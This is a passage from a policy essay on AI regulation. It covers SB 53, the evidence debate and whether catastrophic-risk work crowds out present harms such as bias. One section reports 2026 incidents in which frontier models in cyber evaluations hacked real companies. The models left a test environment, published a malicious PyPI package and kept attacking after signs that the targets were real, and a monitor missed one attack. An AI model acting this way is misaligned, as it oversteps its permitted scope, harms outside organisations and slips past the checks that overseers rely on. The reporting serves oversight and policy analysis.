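The shuttle example also shows that evidence can exist before a disaster, since engineers had warned about the danger before the last launch. The California report says that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

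These biases mean that a lack of evidence of harm is only weak evidence of safety. They don't show that AI is dangerous, since a harmless technology would also have no record of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues say that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is also a reason to adopt rules on how developers work, such as documentation and reporting requirements.

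### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and invite the reader to guess who said what. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a paper opposing climate action in 1990, and one from the 2024 letter on SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

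The California report, which Li co-led, covers the tobacco case in more detail. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. In public, the companies emphasised uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Litigation eventually forced the companies to reveal what they knew, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

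The resemblance in wording proves little by itself, because an honest scientist with weak evidence would also ask for more. The tobacco companies were wrong because good evidence already existed and they concealed it. The comparison would count against today's critics only if AI companies had similar evidence and were hiding or denying it. The California report says it doesn't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

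Fossil fuels are a closer parallel, because the worst harm was still a prediction. The California report describes a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, that linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative. Outsiders could have checked those models against physics and temperature records, but they can't yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe this way. The parallel therefore supports opening companies' research to inspection more than any particular restriction.

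### Fifteen rules for producing evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which AI risks are real. Most of them make developers write something down and let others examine it. The table compares them with what SB 53 requires, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill just before it passed:

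| Objective | Requirement in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| 1. A government institute to study AI risks | None |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | None |
| 3. Basic facts about each model and its intended behaviour | Release date, languages, uses and restrictions, but not size |
| 4. Internal risk assessments | Published summaries, from large developers |
| 5. Independent risk assessments | Large developers must say how far outsiders were involved |
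| 6. Plans to reduce risks | Published framework, from large developers |
| 7. Regular reports on a model's use and effects after release | None |
| 8. Description of security measures | Part of the framework |
| 9. Records of computing resources | None |
| 10. Description of shutdown procedures | None specifically |
| 11. Documents open to the public, with full versions for regulators | Published with redactions; developer keeps the full version for five years |
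| 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its rivals' | None |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | None |
| 14. Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees who work on critical safety risks |
| 15. Incident reports | Yes, but mostly limited to incidents that cause harm |

Developers might object that 15 new duties are a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do the most expensive ones, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't be kept from knowing about the products it uses.

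Besides producing information, the objectives would change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court may later use the documents against them. Casper and colleagues want to reverse this incentive by making documentation compulsory, so that the public and the courts can judge how careful each company has been. A developer that must record a danger, and knows a court will compare its response with its rivals', is under strong pressure to reduce the danger. This may be good, but it makes objective 12 similar to the liability in SB 1047, under which courts would also have compared safety plans. Critics who opposed that liability have reason to treat objective 12 differently from the others.

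### Where the two sides agree, and SB 53 as a test

Both groups want disclosure, incident reporting and independent testing of models, and both think governments should act on these now. They disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. Casper and colleagues say governments can require independent risk assessments, while the *Science* paper favors encouraging them. The groups also differ over substantive rules. The 2024 statement requires strong evidence for such rules, while Casper and colleagues say weak evidence may justify delaying them but need not be decisive.

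SB 53 is a good test of whether the critics meant what they said about transparency, because if they had called for evidence only to prevent regulation, they should have opposed this law too. Li did not oppose it, and said in a joint statement with Cuéllar and Chayes that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. The statement appears in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

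Li had opposed SB 1047 a year before she supported SB 53, but the two positions are consistent. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care and no shutdown requirement, and the 2024 statement she signed had already favoured transparency. Her support for SB 53 is evidence that she objected to the kind of rule in SB 1047 rather than to regulation in general. It doesn't show that every critic was sincere, and the technology trade groups that also opposed SB 1047 continued to resist SB 53.

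The words "moves us towards" may also have been chosen carefully, because SB 53 does much more to make companies disclose information than to verify it. The California report says that transparency alone isn't enough and that companies' claims must be independently checked. The legislature had removed the mandatory audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The standards in Li's own report support a case for a stronger law than the one she welcomed, such as one with the yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act.

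### Which mistake is easier to reverse

A legislature that acts before the evidence is clear can make two kinds of error. It can regulate a technology that turns out to be harmless, or fail to regulate one that turns out to be dangerous. The cost of each error depends partly on whether anyone can undo it:

| Choice | If the models are harmless | If the models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Wasted paperwork until repeal | Earlier warning, but perhaps no prevention |
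| Restriction on building or releasing models | Lost research and products, which repeal can't fully restore | Some harm prevented, if the restriction works |
| No rule | No cost | Harm that may be permanent |

A legislature can repeal an unnecessary reporting rule and lose very little. Repealing an unnecessary ban on open weights would allow new releases, but it wouldn't bring back the years of research scientists had missed. Failing to regulate has the widest range of outcomes, from no harm to a mass-casualty attack that nobody can reverse.

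This asymmetry supports early action only if the danger is plausible. Otherwise it would justify rules against any imaginable disaster, so the argument still depends on whether anyone can estimate the risk. The California report cites the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change that put the long-term cost of inaction at 5 percent of GDP or more each year and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1 percent. That comparison was possible because climate scientists had models of warming, but no equivalent calculation exists for AI.

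Early choices can become hard to change. The California report gives the example of the internet, whose designers built it for a small group of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of connected machines in a day. Governments prosecuted the student but left the weaknesses in place, and these became too expensive to remove as the network grew. The report treats this as a reason to act early. But a badly designed law can also become hard to change, once companies have built their procedures around it and auditors earn a living from it.

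Rules that produce evidence limit the damage from both unnecessary regulation and failure to regulate when needed. Suppose a government has imposed an unnecessary restriction that costs $2 billion a year. It would take five years to discover the mistake without reporting rules, but three years with them. The reports would then save $4 billion. At $40 million a year, they would cost $120 million over the three years. Critics who think the danger is exaggerated therefore also have a reason to want good reporting, provided that the reports contain enough information to show whether a restriction is needed.

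The argument for waiting also assumes that smaller failures will give warning before an irreversible one. In 2026 there were several such failures.

### The 2026 break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this led the company to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. The company found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

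Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The three incidents it has studied closely went as follows:

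- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and took passwords and several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
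- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the model's tendency to behave as its developer intends. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September after testing it. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and changed the evidence available to it. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

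Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when the researchers reran it.

### What the break-ins show about loss of control

The incidents show that frontier models can carry out real attacks over many hours without the developer intending it or noticing at the time. They also show that tests can miss this kind of behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. When it tried one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

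But Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. The models had been told to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It believes one of its released safeguards would have stopped all three incidents it studied closely. The damage was also far short of a catastrophe.

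OpenAI's case is closer to what people usually mean by loss of control, because its models broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake. A separate incident suggests that better barriers won't be enough. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

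The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a reckless system would fail early tests is mixed. These models failed in tests, and Anthropic responded by adding new tests. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This looks like an engineering problem that developers are gradually fixing. However, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 attacked real companies before anyone noticed the failure, and 30 percent is still high.

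The way the incidents came to light supports Casper and colleagues on disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the incidents because OpenAI had published its own case, and Anthropic's first search missed one. If neither company had looked for incidents or disclosed them, there might have been no evidence to debate.

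SB 53 probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a critical safety incident under the law must involve one of the following:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage;
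- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Anthropic describes stolen data and credentials but no injuries, and it found no attempt to evade oversight. By that account, none of its four incidents meets the law's definition. The legislature limited some of these categories to actual harm in response to the bill's opponents, so the law can exclude the near misses that would be most useful as early warnings. Researchers on both sides of the evidence debate have reason to want a broader definition.

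### Whether the evidence now supports stronger rules

In October METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

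Critics of regulation can cite METR's judgement that the current risk is low. But if the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, that judgement will become less reassuring as they improve, and AI has usually improved faster than forecasters expected. METR also saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader who relied on the public report alone would have been too confident, which is a good argument for independent review.

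In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that the summer's incidents called for binding safety standards set by the government, because transparency alone would fall short. The incidents show that voluntary precautions failed, but they are less helpful for deciding what the standards should require. Isolating test environments from the internet is an obvious candidate, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented its own cases. The science is still unsettled for broader standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review that Casper co-wrote, found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus".

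Some of the objectors' positions had already shifted before the break-ins. Li co-led the California report, and Bommasani was a lead writer. Published in June 2025, it found that evidence had grown for both weapons risks and loss of control. Joseph Gonzalez, who had predicted that SB 1047 would kill open-source models, was a senior advisor. The report still recommended judging models by marginal risk, and it took no position on any bill. Li supported SB 53 three months after the report, ten months before the first break-in became public. She accepted a reporting law on the evidence of 2025, but that doesn't show whether the evidence of 2026 would persuade her to accept a duty of care.

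## Whether present harms such as bias and errors should come first

In her 2024 essay, Li complained that SB 1047 "does not address the potential harms of AI advancement, including bias and deepfakes". SB 53, which she supported, doesn't address them either. Other academics go further and argue that work on catastrophic risk comes at the expense of people whom AI systems already harm.

That objection combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

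- Distraction: talk of catastrophe makes people pay less attention to present harms.
- Crowding out: governments have limited time and money, so what they spend on catastrophic risk is lost to present harms.
- Moral priority: people who are being harmed now have a stronger claim to protection than people who might be harmed later.

A person could accept the moral claim while thinking the other two are false.

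### What the critics said

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later, four of that paper's authors replied that they wanted something other than a pause.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) says it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Gebru, Bender and colleagues were responding to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on training powerful AI systems. They complained that the letter ignored worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people. They also thought that describing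 AI as a powerful mind shifts blame from companies to machines. Bender repeated the argument later that year in a *Scientific American* essay with Alex Hanna, a colleague of Gebru's.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wrote in 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Margaret Mitchell made a moral argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

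These critics are open to regulation. Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them accountable for what their products generate. In one respect that is more demanding than SB 1047, which would have made developers answer only for catastrophes. Li objected to SB 1047 partly because it would have held developers liable for other people's misuse, so she and Gebru's group criticised frontier safety for nearly opposite reasons.

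### What present harms look like

Discrimination by software is older than chatbots. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program scored patients by how much it predicted they would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

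Language models can have similar biases. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested how changing the names on more than 500 CVs for nine occupations affected the way models ranked them. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1 percent of tests, and names associated with women in only 11.1 percent. Both studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may be less biased. But employers and hospitals don't need a frontier model to screen people, so a law with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss many of the systems they use.

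Frontier models give wrong answers too. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented.

How often a model gives false answers depends partly on how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of the company's models on short factual questions. They were right about equally often, 24 percent of the time for o4-mini and 22 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong 75 percent of the time because it almost never declined to answer, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong 26 percent of the time and declined 52 percent of the time. The questions were chosen to be hard, so these rates don't represent ordinary use, but the difference suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

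The most serious allegations concern chatbots' effects on vulnerable people. Since 2025 several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions or suicides of relatives, some of them teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025.

OpenAI is one of the main companies that frontier laws cover, but those laws would do little about these complaints. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe requires a single large incident, so harm that a chatbot does to one user at a time would never qualify, however many users it harmed.

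### Whether talk of catastrophe changes what people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two experiments included only Americans, and the other was split equally between British and American participants.

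In each experiment, the researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. A second read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

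The headlines about catastrophe worked, in the sense that they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen compared with the control group. The changes were:

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
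| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

Only the fall in perceived impact fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. It also did not appear in the June experiment, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and each rated more statements. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

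The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concluded from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes made a more careful claim in a 2025 University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured what people said right after reading a few headlines. Asking someone to rate bias or job losses also reminds them of those problems. A person who had read only about extinction for a year might still rate bias as serious when asked, yet never raise it with a politician.

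Public concern also differs from legislative attention because legislators have limited time. A survey respondent can rate both bias and catastrophe ten out of ten, but a committee that uses its only hearing of the month for biological weapons can't use it for hiring software. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

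### How distraction might work in politics

Critics have suggested several ways talk of catastrophe could affect policy even if it doesn't change public opinion. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected four of these from the press. For each, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of catastrophe causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter that Gebru and colleagues attacked.

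- Talk of catastrophe makes AI seem powerful and attracts investment. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics and civil society groups also signed the main public statement on extinction risk, and that executives were already powerful.
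- Companies use it to steer discussion towards the future. The reply is that companies still react to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI. In 2024, however, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

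The answer about executives is the weakest. A list of signatories doesn't show who gets meetings with ministers, and a company could benefit from talk of future risk without having started it. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible in principle. Their last reply can be checked more thoroughly by counting laws.

### What legislators have passed

Frontier safety makes up a small share of AI legislation in American states, which suggests that it is not crowding out other work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classified 2.9 percent of that year's state AI bills as concerning frontier and foundation models, compared with 11.7 percent for automated decisions and high-risk AI, 9.6 percent for employment and 8.8 percent for health.

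The laws that passed show the same pattern. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 AI laws that year, 65 of them on deepfakes. Only one, SB 53, was a frontier safety law, though New York's governor had not yet decided on the RAISE Act. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reported that states had passed another 109 AI laws by July 2026. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. Illinois was the only state close to adding a full frontier safety law.

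Counting laws measures effort only crudely, since SB 1047 probably took more political work than a dozen deepfake bills. Many laws on present harms are also narrow. MultiState found that 110 of the 136 laws placed no specific duties on private developers or on companies that use AI. Most of the rest dealt with a single profession or use.

Legislation against discrimination, the harm Li named first, has fared worst. No broad law against algorithmic discrimination passed in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest. Colorado had passed such a law in 2024, but its legislators delayed it and then cut it back heavily in 2026. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of protection against algorithmic discrimination. Frontier safety laws were advancing at the same time, as people who believe that frontier safety crowds out present harms would predict.

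There are other explanations for the collapse. President Trump's December 2025 order threatened to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome but spared those on child safety, and Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators towards chatbots. The administration also opposed state frontier laws, so its opposition can't explain the whole difference. The two kinds of law also have different opponents. A broad discrimination law could be harder to pass just because it affects employers, banks, landlords and hospitals in every district, while a frontier law places duties on a handful of developers.

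In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal AI documents by the risks they covered. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include both proposals and enacted laws. A risk counted as covered in detail if a document set out specific measures against it.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents covering it in detail |
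|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, but almost equal numbers cover each in detail. Loss of control, the danger Gebru and colleagues consider most fanciful, gets about as little attention as damage to jobs. The count leaves out general laws, such as civil rights statutes that forbid hiring discrimination, so it understates the legal protection against some present harms. Because it combines six years, it also can't show whether attention to one risk fell when attention to another rose.

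### Where the money goes

Governments spend little on testing frontier models. CAISI, the American centre that does this work, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The 2026 funding was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

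By comparison, the EEOC, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, had $435.4 million, though very little of its work concerns AI. If Congress closed CAISI and gave all its money to the EEOC, the EEOC's budget would rise by only about 2.3 percent. Crowding out would be more plausible if CAISI grew to the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thinks it needs.

A change in policy has done more than a lack of money to weaken protection against biased software. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* reported that the EEOC planned to close nearly all pending complaints based solely on unintentional discrimination. Biased software usually discriminates unintentionally, as the hospital program did. The plan followed executive orders from President Trump and was unrelated to frontier safety.

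Private funding for the critics' work also continued after human extinction from AI became a public topic in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The yearly amount rose, though the foundation might have given more if extinction had not become a public topic.

The best evidence that concern about extreme risks crowds out work on present harms comes from Britain. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as The Independent later reported. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that it would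 "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government institute had dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and warned that using frontier models in national security could itself create dangers.

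An official body responsible for both kinds of harm had dropped one of them, which is the kind of choice Buolamwini warned about. But Kyle said that other government programmes were dealing with bias, so whether people lost protection depends on how good those programmes are. The institute also kept some present harms, since Kyle's letter lists fraud and child sexual abuse among its subjects, along with chemical and biological weapons. Its focus moved from social problems towards crime and security, rather than from present harms to future ones.

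### Whether known victims should come first

The moral claim doesn't depend on any of these counts. The simplest version is that a harm that is certain matters more than an equally large one that may never happen. Almost everyone agrees with this, but the harms in this debate are not equally large.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One is certain to save 100 lives a year. The other would halve the chance of an attack that would kill a million people. If the chance of that attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the second programme saves 500 lives a year on average. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves 50. The right choice therefore depends on a probability that, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody can estimate well.

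A stronger version of the claim gives extra weight to people who are already suffering. If the government gave each of them the same weight as five possible victims, the two programmes would be equal at a chance of 1 in 1,000. Some extra weight is reasonable, because society may owe a remedy to people it has already failed. But if known victims always came first, governments would have to stop building flood defences and testing new medicines until they had helped everyone already in trouble.

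Rules on present harms are also preventive, and most of the people they benefit are unknown in advance. If a company had to disclose its training data, as Gebru and colleagues want, this might protect a job applicant who hasn't yet applied. The main difference between rules against bias and rules against catastrophe is therefore the evidence that the harm will happen, since there are many documented cases of bias and none of an AI catastrophe. The 2026 break-ins added a little to the evidence for loss of control.

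Another version of the moral claim is about who decides which harms matter. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, and artists whose work companies have taken. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that "risk" is never a neutral measure, because a regulator has to decide whose risk counts and how much is acceptable. Fry thinks those decisions tend to repeat existing inequalities.

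The definition of catastrophe in the FRONTIER Act illustrates Fry's point. Suppose a faulty hiring system costs 500,000 people $4,000 each in lost wages. The $2 billion total would not count as a catastrophe, because the losses come from separate decisions and aren't property damage. It makes sense for a law about catastrophes to exclude these losses. The exclusion would be unfair only if legislators treated such a law as all the protection people need.

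Narayanan and Kapoor set similar priorities for a practical reason. In *The New "Normal"* (2026), a review of their work for Jotwell, Paul Ohm explains that they consider aggressive safety laws premature because such laws would aim at the wrong targets. They compare legislators today with people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not have predicted electricity or computers. Ohm adds that this objection does not extend to laws on harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. The argument is strongest against laws about superintelligence and less convincing against laws about cyberattacks, which today's models can already carry out.

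### Duties that could serve both aims

Supporters of frontier laws often reply that the same rules can reduce both kinds of harm. Incident reports can cover a chatbot that encouraged a suicide as easily as one that helped with a weapon. An auditor examining a company's models for safety could test them for discrimination too. If companies disclosed their training data, as Gebru and colleagues asked, researchers could more easily look for both bias and dangerous biological information.

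The laws passed so far make little use of this overlap. SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes in its comparison with American rules. The deadline applies only to the law's narrow list of critical safety incidents, which doesn't include advice that endangers one person, even though the quoted wording seems to cover a suicidal user. The yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act likewise check a company's precautions against catastrophe, so an auditor would have no duty to look for bias.

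Legislators could easily fix this by widening the definition of an incident, since the reporting system would already exist. They have also begun to apply ideas from frontier regulation to present harms. Babwah Brennen describes a California bill, still pending in July 2026, that would require companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them. Assessment before release was central to the case for frontier regulation in 2023.

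### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and interact until society can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived.

For example, deepfakes that would not look like a catastrophic risk individually might lead people to distrust official announcements, while AI-assisted attacks make power and payment systems less reliable. If a major cyberattack then cut off electricity, many people might ignore government instructions, and the disruption would last longer and do more damage as a result.

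If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also addresses catastrophic risk, so legislators don't always have to choose between them. Her argument also shows that laws that count only single large incidents can miss damage that builds up slowly. Judging open models by their marginal risk has a similar problem, because each new model looks safe compared with the last.

But gradual harm leaves time to respond. The suits against OpenAI and the laws on chatbots are attempts to correct a problem before it grows, and nobody has shown that AI harms are accumulating faster than societies can correct them. Not every present harm leads towards collapse, either. A biased hiring tool is unjust even if it has no effect on a country's ability to survive a crisis, so the case against it doesn't depend on Kasirzadeh's argument.

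### Where the aims still conflict

Some regulatory choices would help with one kind of harm and do little for the other, most clearly the choice of which companies to cover. A high compute threshold limits a law to a few developers, which is sensible if only the most capable models could cause a catastrophe. But protecting people from biased decisions requires duties on the thousands of organisations that use AI, whatever the size of their models. Swoboda and colleagues give the technical example of removing biased and toxic text from training data, which helps with present harms but, on some accounts of existential risk, would not reduce that risk at all.

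Disclosure can also create a conflict. Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish their model designs so that outsiders can hold them accountable. Someone who wants to limit the spread of powerful AI would keep some of those details secret, because the details could help others build a similar model. Regulators could see the full documents while the public gets an edited version, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator.

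To catch someone trying to make a weapon, a company has to monitor its users' conversations, including those of people asking about their health or marriage. More monitoring may reduce catastrophic risk, but it also increases a present harm, the loss of privacy.

Frontier safety regulation would conflict most directly with efforts to address present harms if a political bargain tied it to limits on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's limits would leave most state laws on chatbots and deepfakes in place, but the Senate draft that Stan described would override state AI laws more broadly. If Congress passed a frontier safety law on the Senate draft's terms, it could cancel protections against present harms in many states at once, which would be a much clearer case of crowding out than anything in the record so far.

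## Whether to restrict models or strengthen society's defences

Rules about how people use AI could avoid some of these conflicts, because they can cover both a biased hiring tool and a cyberattack, whatever the size of the model. Yann LeCun and Surya Ganguli wanted the law to work this way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the idea furthest in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want regulators to concentrate on uses and governments to build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They reject nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI.

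In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed societies deeply but over decades. They expect people to stay in control of it without drastic measures.

### Regulating how people use AI

Britain has tried regulating how AI is used. A 2022 government policy paper said that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe how the government left AI to existing regulators, such as those for finance, competition and data protection, and asked them to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new duties. A financial regulator already knows how to recognise an unfair lending decision, whether a person or an AI made it. But the government had acknowledged in 2021 that separate regulators might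 contradict each other or impose overlapping rules.

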